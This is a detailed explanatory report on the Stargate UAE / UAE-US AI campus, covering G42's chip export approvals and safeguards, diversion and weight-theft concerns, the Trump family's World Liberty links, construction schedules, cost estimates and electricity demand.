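Just Security says instead that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. The two figures are compatible if Just Security counted total facility power, since multiplying 70 megawatts of IT power by 1.4, Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and losses, gives 98 megawatts. If the first phase's 200 megawatts also include cooling, the 35,000 chips would use 42 to 49% of that power.

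A bigger uncertainty is what the Commerce Department counted as one GB300. If it meant modules with two graphics processors each, the approval would cover 70,000 processors and 140 megawatts, or 70% of the first phase. The department called them "chips", so the lower figure is more likely. It also set the limit as an "equivalent", so G42 could presumably buy a different number of other models, as long as their combined computing power stayed within the limit.

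### Whose share OpenAI's chips come from

Neither government has said whether chips for OpenAI count against G42's fifth or against the share for American companies.

Before the campus was announced, Bloomberg's sources named OpenAI as one of the companies that might use the American share of the chips. Oracle's licences also suggest that OpenAI would use that share, if any of the chips they covered were for Stargate UAE. SemiAnalysis also understood G42's fifth to be for its own cloud and data centers.

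G42 suggested otherwise when it got its approval, saying in a press release that the decision would speed up Stargate UAE, which it described as "being built by G42 for OpenAI" (G42, 2025). That description fits better with Epoch AI's view that G42 will probably own the cluster's chips. But G42 listed several other projects that would benefit, and it did not say how many of the 35,000 chips would go to each.

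OpenAI would probably have needed part of the American share of the chips as well as G42's. The full gigawatt needs about 500,000 GB300 chips, and Epoch AI expects it to be running around the start of 2028. G42's share for 2025 to 2027 would have supplied at most 300,000 by then, and only if BIS had approved every chip and G42 had kept none for its own cloud. After the first phase, 200,000 would be left for the other 800 megawatts, which would be enough only if later chip models drew twice as much power each.

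The split mattered less after July 2026, when a new American rule ended individual licences for approved recipients.

### How G42 is supposed to guard the chips

The Commerce Department did not publish the conditions attached to G42's approval. The Middle East Institute urged it to do so in January 2026, arguing that companies needed to know the rules before they invested. Most public information about the safeguards therefore comes from G42, the Emirati government and Microsoft, all of which had an interest in making them sound strong.

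G42 keeps the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on its data centers and on everyone who uses them. The system is older than the campus. G42's subsidiary Core42 was already running H100s in it in October 2024, according to Gulf News' *Core42 expands AI cloud offering with Nvidia*. Two articles by Semafor, from 2024 and 2025, describe how G42 protects its data centers:

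- It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there.
- It uses only hardware from Western countries in new buildings. In older ones, it removed parts with ties to China, even if they were unplugged.
- It keeps the computers physically separate from systems such as security cameras and cooling, so that a hacker who breaks into a camera cannot get from there to the servers.
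- It encrypts the computing systems to FIPS 140-2, an American government standard.
- It records activity throughout the site and looks for unusual changes in how much computing a customer uses.
- It hired contractors of the US Defense Department to attack its defences and find weaknesses, as Semafor (2024) reported.

The records of computing use are meant to catch customers who secretly train large AI models, since training's long, steady load should stand out. It is harder to identify a customer from usage, because a Chinese company could rent chips through a front company elsewhere. Preventing this depends on "know your customer" checks, in which the data center's operator establishes who is behind an order and what they want the computing for. The two governments promised in May 2025 to strengthen these checks. Microsoft and G42 had already committed to them in their 2024 assurance agreement,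 along with standards for cybersecurity, physical security and export controls.

Outsiders are supposed to check G42's work. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight" by both governments. He did not say who the auditors were or whether they would publish anything. The November approval added reports to BIS.

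G42 has also announced a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously show where the American chips are, who controls them and what they are running. G42 says it intends to verify the chips' location and use cryptography to track the computing done on them, but it has not explained how either would work. The system could be an improvement on the periodic reports that American officials rely on now. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that it could give "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

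The State Department was more cautious in its April 2026 readout of a working group meeting on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the department as acknowledging G42's progress on its "already operational" Regulated Technology Environment. But G42 and its American partners were only "exploring" the common operating picture, so officials probably could not use it yet. The department also promised the UAE continued access to American AI chips, on condition of "demonstrable security compliance".

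### The first delivery

On 8 May 2026, Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered" and that more were on the way. He did not say how many had arrived. The South China Morning Post reported that they were Blackwell Ultra chips, the type used in GB300 systems, and that they had arrived in early May.

Microsoft and G42 had both imported Nvidia H100s into the UAE under Biden, so these were not the country's first advanced Nvidia chips. "First" most likely refers to the November approval, which Al Otaiba mentioned in the same context, according to Ata's Gulf News report, *Al Otaiba*. Al Otaiba expected further deliveries in the coming months and said the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon".

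Just Security found that this batch was still the only one known to have reached G42 when the rules changed in July. Even with the full 35,000 chips, the first phase would have been about 65,000 short. The rest would have had to come from Oracle's licences or another approval.

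## The American dispute over building in the Gulf

G42 waited so long for its chips partly because many people in Washington, not all of them Democrats, did not want it to have them. Officials in Trump's Commerce Department resisted, and the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Jim Banks have each sponsored bills on AI chips with Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat who has attacked the deal most persistently. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) lists the bills. Objections to the Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon have come mostly from Democrats.

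### Diversion to China

China could benefit from chips in Abu Dhabi if someone smuggled them out of the country or if a Chinese company rented time on them over the internet. Critics think G42's history makes both more likely.

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Huawei had supplied G42's technology infrastructure and that Biden officials were pressing G42 to cut its ties with companies like Huawei. The United States had imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2020 over its alleged links to China's military. The CIA had written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Xiao responded at a conference that week that he had not finished reading the Times article (Fortune, 2023). The Wire China searched corporate records and press releases and found more links between G42 and Chinese high-tech industries.

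A more serious allegation followed in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had passed through Huawei to the Chinese military, which used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye, two sources told the newspaper that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, noted that these missiles reportedly outrange some American ones.

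The missile story rests on anonymous accounts of secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot check it. Accounts also differ on whose technology was involved. Middle East Eye describes it as G42's, while *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, calls it American. If it was G42's own software, the episode is strong evidence about the company's judgement but weaker evidence about whether it would break American export rules.

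G42's supporters answer that the company has changed. In 2023, the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran operative, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether Washington could trust G42 with advanced technology. He also came to relay Washington's expectations to Emirati officials, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which retells a Wall Street Journal article. G42 then cut back its Chinese ties and accepted extra security requirements, which helped make Microsoft's 2024 investment possible.

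G42's break with China was not entirely clean. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund in 2024, so the investments left G42 but were still held in Abu Dhabi. Senate Banking Democrats suspect that G42 was trying to disguise its ties to China.

Critics distrust the UAE as well as the company. In August 2026, Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the UAE had long been a leading hub for diverting controlled technology to China and the Middle East. She added in the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the UAE belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites five people who said that career staff at the Commerce Department had given similar warnings, but the administration ignored them.

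The department takes a more favorable view of the UAE's record. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it called the country "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there to work with local authorities. It gave no figures for how much diversion this work had stopped.

Smuggling is the easier danger to guard against at Stargate UAE, because the chips will be installed in racks of 72 at a known site, OpenAI and Oracle will operate them, and inspectors can count them. The UAE's record as a smuggling hub is a better argument against selling chips to small dealers there than against building this campus.

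Remote use is harder to prevent, and until late 2026 American law had a large gap. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A data center abroad could therefore serve a Chinese company that could not legally buy the same chips. In the UAE, conditions in individual licences filled this gap. When the July 2026 rule exempted G42 from licensing, those conditions stopped applying to its new chips, and Just Security warned that this removed the limits on Chinese access.

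The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to a data center anywhere that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then.

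The rule also applies to G42. BIS placed the rule in Part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July rule an approved company must still obey Part 744. Just Security's warning was correct when it was published, but BIS has since dealt with the most obvious part of it.

The remaining limits depend on knowledge and on a numerical threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia lists twice that speed because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros.

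- 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units per H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s
- 750 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 300 GB300 chips

These 300 chips would draw about 0.6 megawatts, or 0.3% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. The number of chips would be lower if BIS counted the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. Chinese companies can therefore rent only a very small part of the site without a license, and the operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centers.

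The rule still depends on finding out who the customer is. An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and although data centers must check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, a well-disguised front company might pass the check. BIS has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, including by downgrading their status under the export rules. That gives the UAE, which has only just gained its new status, a reason to check customers carefully.

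### Moving computing power abroad

Some critics would object to the campus even if no Chinese company ever used it. A Just Security article argues that control over computing may prove to be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave it away for very little. A month before the campus deal, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) warned the administration to beware of Emirati courtship.

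The GAIN AI Act, a bill by Warren and Banks, would make companies give American buyers priority before exporting advanced chips to "countries of concern". Warren's staff count the UAE as one of these countries. The Senate passed an earlier version in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The administration argues that building in the Gulf makes America stronger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", as The National reported in May 2025. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly describes the deals as a way to tie important Gulf infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology and give American companies new markets. The UAE has also promised to match its own data centers with investment in America.

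Whether the campus adds to American capacity depends on whether electricity or chips are in short supply. If American companies have more chips than they can power at home, the campus can run chips that would otherwise sit idle. But if chips are in short supply, every chip in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for an American site. Emirati investment in American data centers does not solve this problem, because those data centers need chips too. At the reported limit, the UAE would take a gigawatt's worth of chips every year.

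Building in the Gulf was not much faster either. In a model by two Just Security contributors, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the Iran war, compared with two years in the United States. That two-month difference is a weak reason to move computing abroad. The better reason would be that Abu Dhabi can supply several gigawatts in one place, which a 100-megawatt comparison doesn't test.

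Supporters also warn that the UAE will turn to China if Washington refuses it. Altman made this argument in 2024, and it has some force because China already had a foothold in the region. But the threat was not very credible for a project of this size, because Huawei offered only a few thousand older chips, about 1% of what Stargate UAE needs. Xiao gave America's lead as a reason for dropping G42's Chinese AI partners. "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain," he told an interviewer quoted by Fortune (2023).

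G42's history suggests that withholding chips can work, at least for a while. G42 removed Huawei's equipment because it wanted American technology and could not get enough of it otherwise. Giving the UAE what it wants does not guarantee loyalty, since MGX has recently put more money into a Paris data center whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. Just Security interprets the investment as an attempt to keep options outside both the American and Chinese camps. CSIS, whose researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, describes the country as trying to balance its relations with Washington and Beijing.

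G42's security measures can't settle this argument, because they control who uses the chips, not which country they are in. Requiring American companies to operate the data centers helps more, because it keeps OpenAI and Oracle, both subject to American law, in charge of the machines. But the land, buildings and power supply remain under Emirati control.

### Stolen models, leverage and surveillance

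An AI company's most valuable property is its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Stealing them is more serious than stealing a chip, because someone with a copy can run the whole model, and the owner may not notice the theft. OpenAI would still face this risk if it used Abu Dhabi only for inference, because the machines need the weights to answer any question.

Warren's August letter quotes a Wall Street Journal report that American agencies had intercepted communications indicating that China hoped to exploit its ties to G42 to steal AI algorithms and other American technology. The Jerusalem Post retold the same article, which covers Gannon's mission, as a story of growing trust. Both accounts can be true, since a company may sincerely want to keep Chinese spies out and still be a good target for them.

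G42's safeguards are a reasonable defense against outside hackers. Separating the servers from other systems and screening staff block some easy methods of attack. Encryption protects the model's weights in storage and in transit, but the servers have to decrypt them to run the model.

The safeguards are less convincing against the host government. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, also controls G42, so G42 would not be an independent landlord if an Emirati intelligence service wanted the weights. OpenAI can reduce the danger by keeping its own staff in charge of the servers or by leaving its most advanced models out of Abu Dhabi. The US government has few legal means of requiring either. The Biden chip rule restricted exports of some advanced models' weights, but the Trump administration never enforced those restrictions, and the November rule removed them. Just Security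 also argues that dropping the licences has left Washington with less visibility and less legal authority to protect weights in the Gulf.

A host state can also use a data center as leverage without stealing anything. It could delay permits, interrupt the power or hint that American companies would suffer if Washington opposed it on another issue. Just Security expects the UAE to gain influence over American AI policy.

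The UAE also depends on the United States. The campus needs new American chips every few years, as well as software and spare parts, and BIS can tighten the export rules again. How much leverage the UAE gains will depend on how much of OpenAI's computing ends up there. Stargate UAE would be slightly smaller than OpenAI's first Stargate campus in Texas, so losing it would hurt the company but probably not cripple it. Five gigawatts shared among OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others would give Abu Dhabi much more leverage.

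The UAE's record of surveillance makes these worries more concrete. *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries*, a Reuters investigation republished by Geo News, describes Project Raven, an Emirati hacking unit that employed former American intelligence workers. It draws on accounts from Lori Stroud, a former member who had spent a decade at the National Security Agency, and eight other former members who spoke anonymously. Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* adds that the Emiratis' American hackers intercepted emails between Qatar's Sheikha Moza bint Nasser and Michelle Obama, then the First Lady, even though the UAE was an American partner.

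According to Senate Banking Democrats, Peng Xiao used to run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati tool for tracking users' movements and conversations.

The safeguards on the chips do little to prevent surveillance by the UAE. Customer checks exist mainly to keep China out, and the July rule lets Emirati government agencies obtain advanced chips without a licence. If OpenAI serves the region from Abu Dhabi, users' conversations will pass through machines in the UAE, where courts and security services could demand access. Users' protection would depend largely on how OpenAI stores their data and whether it is willing to refuse such demands.

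Some members of Congress also object to rewarding the UAE because of its foreign policy, a concern that security measures at a data center could not resolve. In May 2025, the State Department approved $1.4 billion in arms sales to the country over the objections of members who cited evidence that it was arming the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies doing so.

### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

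Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who soon became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract with Eric Trump to buy 49% of the company for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. According to a summary of the Journal's report by Bloomberg News (2026), $187 million of the first $250 million instalment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the Witkoffs, together about 87% of the instalment.

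A company spokesperson confirmed the sale to Fortune (Weiss, 2026). The investment also brought Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, onto World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

In a separate deal in May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, the Emirati fund that had invested in OpenAI, would use USD1 to make a $2 billion investment in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The $2 billion went to Binance, not the Trumps, but a stablecoin's issuer keeps the dollars that buyers pay for it and earns interest on them. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family for as long as Binance held the tokens.

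Here is how the business deals line up with the decisions on chips:

| Date | World Liberty and its Emirati partners | American decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives agree to buy 49% | |
| March 2025 | | The administration gives the go-ahead for a chip deal after his visit |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces MGX's payment in USD1 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | | Trump withdraws the Biden chip rule and the two countries unveil the campus |
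| October 2025 | | The first reported licences go to American companies, not G42 |
| November 2025 | | The Commerce Department approves 35,000 chips for G42 |
| January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the 49% stake | |
| July 2026 | | G42 no longer needs individual licences |

The sequence looks bad, but it doesn't show that the money caused the decisions. Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy actions that helped the UAE after the investment and write that these actions raise the "possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. Some of these actions are weak evidence of one. The withdrawal of the Biden chip rule, for example, also benefited dozens of countries whose rulers had not invested in World Liberty.

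The slow chip approvals also make a simple purchase of favours less likely. G42 got its first licence ten months after the 49% deal, and it covered only a third of the company's reported yearly share. Officials may have wanted the deal for other things the UAE offered, including $1.4 trillion in promised investment and, later, support for the United States in the Iran war.

Other facts make the suspicion hard to dismiss. The buyers kept the stake secret while one of them was negotiating with both the president's family, its new partner, and the president's government. The administration later overrode its own export control staff. In the July rule, it promised that BIS would "favorably review" applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC article, connects MGX to the Binance payment.

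The White House replies that there is no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The trust keeps Trump out of day-to-day business, but he can still profit from that business. Warren puts Trump's own windfall from the Emirati deal at $263 million. His sons also co-founded World Liberty, and one of them signed the contract, so the trust is managed by family members who could tell him about the deal.

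In a February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren and Senator Andy Kim asked for a review of the stake by CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. After the July rule, Warren called on Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, to testify. In her August letter, she asked whether the Commerce Department had studied the risk of Chinese access to G42's chips and demanded copies of any analysis. She also wants Congress to hold up cryptocurrency legislation unless it stops Trump and his family from profiting.

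The business relationship has continued. World Liberty is seeking a bank charter, and Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors hold 49% of the holding company it created for the purpose, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). In November, a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the timing of the original investment, and the White House and the company denied any conflict, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

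This objection concerns how officials in Washington reached their decisions, so better guards and audits in Abu Dhabi would not resolve it. The officials' internal records and sworn testimony might resolve it. Warren can request both, but as the senior member of the committee's minority she cannot compel the administration to provide them.

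## Building the first 200 megawatts

Khazna was already building the data halls while officials in Washington argued over the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce described Trump's visit in May 2025 as "breaking ground" on the gigawatt, but work on the site had begun earlier. Mubadala's chief, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who showed Trump a model of the campus that day, later said in the Milken Institute's *Michael Milken in Conversation with His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak* (2025) that crews had by then started "early foundation works". In October 2025, Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, praised what the programme had achieved "in just 12 months", which puts its start at around October 2024, well before anyone announced a campus.

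Satellite images suggest that construction of the data centers started later. Epoch AI dates the clearing of land for the first two buildings to 9 June 2025. The earlier work may have been on another part of the site, and Al Naqbi's 12 months probably included design work, which would not appear in satellite images. Either way, the Emiratis spent money before they had a deal. Al Mubarak said the project depended on an agreement between the two governments and on finding the right partners.

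### Building while the engineers finish the design

G42 calls Khazna's method "design-to-build". On a conventional project, engineers complete the drawings and contractors bid for the work before construction starts. Khazna overlapped these steps. In an update on 16 October 2025, carried by The National, G42 reported that the civil, structural and architectural work was well advanced, while Khazna was still finalizing the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. Builders can pour a foundation once they know a building's size and weight, before engineers have decided where every pipe will go.

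Khazna had also finished ordering its "long-lead" equipment, the items that take longest to arrive, which are typically transformers, switchgear, backup generators and large chillers. The first mechanical systems had reached the site, and factories had started making key modular components, which crews can install as finished units instead of building them on site. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* lists the installation of mechanical and electrical systems among the work already under way.

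Overlapping the work makes late changes expensive, because crews may have to tear out something they have just built. Planners made such a change in 2026, when they added protection against air attack.

Al Mubarak gave the most detailed progress figures on 5 December 2025, at a Milken Institute conference. He said more than 5,000 people were working on the site. They had put up steelwork weighing almost one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower, or roughly 11,000 tonnes if he meant the tower's iron frame, and poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. The conference transcript has "square meters", but *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gives cubic metres, the normal unit for concrete.

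Al Mubarak did not say how much concrete or steel the finished buildings would need, so these figures don't show what share of the work was complete. A satellite image from three weeks earlier is more helpful. According to Epoch AI, it shows two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of any others.

### The opening date

The partners originally promised 200 megawatts in 2026, a date that Ambassador Al Otaiba repeated in May 2025 and G42 repeated in October. Al Mubarak narrowed it to the third quarter of 2026. In early September, Khazna told Bloomberg that it was on track to deliver the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The third quarter ended without any announcement of an opening.

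| Date of statement | Who made it | Capacity | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The partners | 200 MW | 2026 |
| October 2025 | G42 | 200 MW | 2026 |
| December 2025 | Al Mubarak | 200 MW | Third quarter of 2026 |
| May 2026 | UAE embassy in Washington | 200 MW | "Very soon" |
| June and July 2026 | UAE embassy in Washington | 500 MW | By the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Khazna | 200 MW | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
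| October 2026 | G42 | 200 MW | 2026, no exact date |

Khazna could therefore say it was "on track" and still be up to six months later than Al Mubarak had promised. None of the companies explained the change. The Iran war, which began in February 2026, is an obvious possible cause, although work continued through it. Another possible cause is that G42 had no chips from its own licence until May. Al Mubarak may also have been too optimistic, since he runs an investor in G42, not the company building the campus.

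The UAE Embassy's figure of 500 megawatts is harder to explain. In May 2026, the embassy was still promising the first 200 megawatts, in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* (2026). Four weeks later, it wrote in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) that the campus's "first 500MW" would come online by the end of the year. The country's commercial attaché repeated the figure on 1 July in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026).

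The embassy mentioned "significant participation" by American partners, so it may have been counting data centers for other American companies on the campus. But three more 100-megawatt buildings would have had to go from bare ground to opening in about 13 months, when the first two needed around 18 even on an optimistic schedule. Khazna and G42 both gave the figure as 200 megawatts again in the autumn, and that is the safer number to use.

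In October 2025, Al Naqbi said Khazna would be building "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months, which could push the opening to between April and October 2027. He may have meant more than the first 200 megawatts, because in the same update G42 promised to deliver those in 2026.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed one from outside the project. The group combines satellite images of the buildings, company statements about power and dates, and its knowledge of which chips will be available when a site opens. It estimates that each building will have a capacity of 100 megawatts, so the full cluster would have ten buildings.

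| | Around December 2026 | Around January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 | 10 |
| IT power | 200 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Capital cost | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,265 | 2,021 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $30,000 | $18,800 |

The last two rows come from dividing figures in the other rows. Between the two dates, electrical power grows fivefold and computing power eightfold, almost certainly because Epoch AI assumes the later buildings will use newer chips. Almost every generation of chips does more computing per watt, and Nvidia should be selling successors to the GB300 by 2028.

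The size of the assumed improvement can be worked out from the table:

- 2,021,000 − 253,000 = 1,768,000 H100-equivalents in the last eight buildings
- 1,768,000 ÷ 800 megawatts = 2,210 per megawatt
- 2,210 ÷ 1,265 ≈ 1.75

Epoch AI thus expects the later buildings to do about 75% more computing with the same electricity. That improvement accounts for about 750,000 of the projected 2 million H100-equivalents.

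The cost rises only fivefold, in line with the power. In Epoch AI's model, a megawatt of new chips evidently costs about the same as a megawatt of old ones. If Nvidia raises its prices along with its chips' performance, $37.9 billion will be too low.

### The comparison with Ajman

Epoch AI's date for the first phase relies heavily on another Khazna project, a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, one of the UAE's northern emirates. The contractor Laing O'Rourke had started work there by October 2024, according to MEED's *Khazna expects to build more 100MW-scale data centres* (2024). Six months later, Khazna described construction as "quickly progressing", according to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025). But the opening slipped by more than a year, to December 2026.

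Ajman is a good comparison because it has the same developer and the same capacity as each of the Abu Dhabi buildings. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman. At Ajman's pace, they would have opened between March and June 2027. Epoch AI still estimated that they would open in December 2026 because it judged that they were being built faster.

To catch up in time, the Abu Dhabi crews had to work about 25 to 50% faster than those in Ajman throughout the following year. They had probably worked even faster than that so far. Land clearing in Abu Dhabi began at least eight months after construction started in Ajman, and by November the crews had cut the gap to six months or less.

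That pace may be hard to keep up. A company with 5,000 workers can put up concrete and steel quickly, but electrical installation and testing come at the end, and adding workers does less to speed up testing. Epoch AI does not say what delayed the Ajman building. If the cause was something Khazna's projects share, such as a supplier or the wait for chips, it could easily have delayed Abu Dhabi too. The estimate also uses an image taken before the Iran war, and Epoch AI doesn't mention the war when it explains its dates.

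The date for the full gigawatt is much less certain. As of November 2025, Epoch AI had seen no expansion beyond the first two buildings. Its optimistic case assumes that Khazna starts the other eight together in December 2025 and finishes them in a year and a half, like the first two. The campus would then reach a gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch's median estimate is January 2028, which allows for staggered starts like those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. To meet that date, the last building would have had to start by about July 2026.

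That looks too early. In October 2025, Al Naqbi aimed to complete the cluster "within the next three years", or by October 2028. A G42 spokesperson told Varghese that the company had no confirmed date for anything after the first 200 megawatts. Since then, the UAE has begun reconsidering where to build the rest of the campus.

### What $30 billion might cover

The most commonly cited cost of Stargate UAE is $30 billion. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September 2026 gives this figure without explaining where it comes from, what it includes or who will pay. Epoch AI's estimate is $37.9 billion, about a quarter higher. It covers construction and computers, but not running costs such as electricity and staff, or replacing the chips when they become obsolete.

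The two figures agree if Reuters' gigawatt is total power rather than IT power, since Epoch AI's model gives $27 billion to $31 billion per gigawatt of total power. Reuters' source may also have used an older estimate, expected a discount on the chips or left something out. The $30 billion can't be for the buildings alone, which cost about $12 billion per gigawatt in the model. It is unlikely to include much of the protection against air attack, since Reuters could not establish how the redesign would affect costs.

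IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release from November, gives a much lower figure, saying the partners put the investment at "up to $10 billion" for the gigawatt. The partners' joint statement of May 2025 gave no price, and the release's numbers are unreliable. At one point it treats 5.2 terawatt-hours as more than 6. Ten billion dollars is plausible for the buildings, or for the first phase including its computers, with some money left over, but not for a complete gigawatt.

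The companies have published little about who pays. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to "build and invest" in the infrastructure, which suggests that G42 would not pay for all of it. G42 has agreed to pay for the buildings. Based on Epoch AI's model, the buildings for the first 200 megawatts would cost about $2.4 billion and the computers $5.2 billion.

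Al Mubarak said in his December 2025 talk that about 35,000 GB300 chips were "coming into this facility". The Commerce Department had recently approved that number for G42. If he was describing a firm plan, G42 is buying at least a third of the first phase's chips, for roughly $1.8 billion including servers and networking. This supports Epoch AI's view that G42 will probably own the chips, but Oracle could still buy the rest. Whoever pays at the start presumably expects to recover the money from OpenAI's use of the cluster. G42's description of the project still gave no cost in October 2026, according to EconoTimes.

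### Whether the first phase is running

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that the first phase is running. In September, Khazna promised it for the fourth quarter, and no later statement has given a more specific date than the year. OpenAI said that month only that it was making "good progress". The latest statement attributed to G42 is from 26 October, when EconoTimes reported that the company expected the 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. In the November press release, the first phase was "supposed to be live this year".

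Epoch AI's 18 November update, which listed zero running capacity, is weak evidence that the site was still idle. Epoch's newest satellite image was a year old by then. Epoch had also set the opening date at 1 December, so its timeline would have shown zero on 18 November even if the site had already been running.

An opening may also be easy to miss. Fattah and colleagues report that the campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, so any announcement may refer only to the UAE-US AI Campus.

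The companies could also mean different things by "opening". Khazna promises to "deliver" 200 megawatts, which a developer can do by handing over finished halls with working power and cooling. Someone then has to install the computers, connect them to the cooling system and test them together. TrendForce, a market research firm cited by IT Business Net, estimates that a GB300 rack with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so filling the first phase would take about 1,400 racks. The 35,000 chips that Al Mubarak mentioned would fill fewer than 500 racks.

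Khazna could therefore meet its deadline with two-thirds of the racks still missing. G42 has been free to buy more chips since the export rule changed in July, but neither it nor Oracle has said how many have reached the site. A partial opening by the end of December is quite possible, but running all 200 megawatts by then would require far larger deliveries since May than anyone has announced.

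## Where the electricity would come from

Running at full power all year, 5 gigawatts of computers would use 43.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. The entire UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The campus would use about a quarter of that amount. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same share. The campus would also use slightly more than the output of Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant, which has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and generates about 40 terawatt-hours a year.

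| Computers | Yearly use at full load | Compared with UAE use in 2025 | Compared with Barakah's output | Load with cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 1.75 TWh | 1% | 4% | 240–280 MW |
| 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 5% | 22% | 1.2–1.4 GW |
| 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 25% | 110% | 6–7 GW |

The last column is calculated by taking the announced gigawatts as IT power and adding Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and losses. On that basis, at the usual 60 to 80% utilization, the full campus would use 32 to 49 terawatt-hours a year, so 43.8 terawatt-hours is a reasonable working figure.

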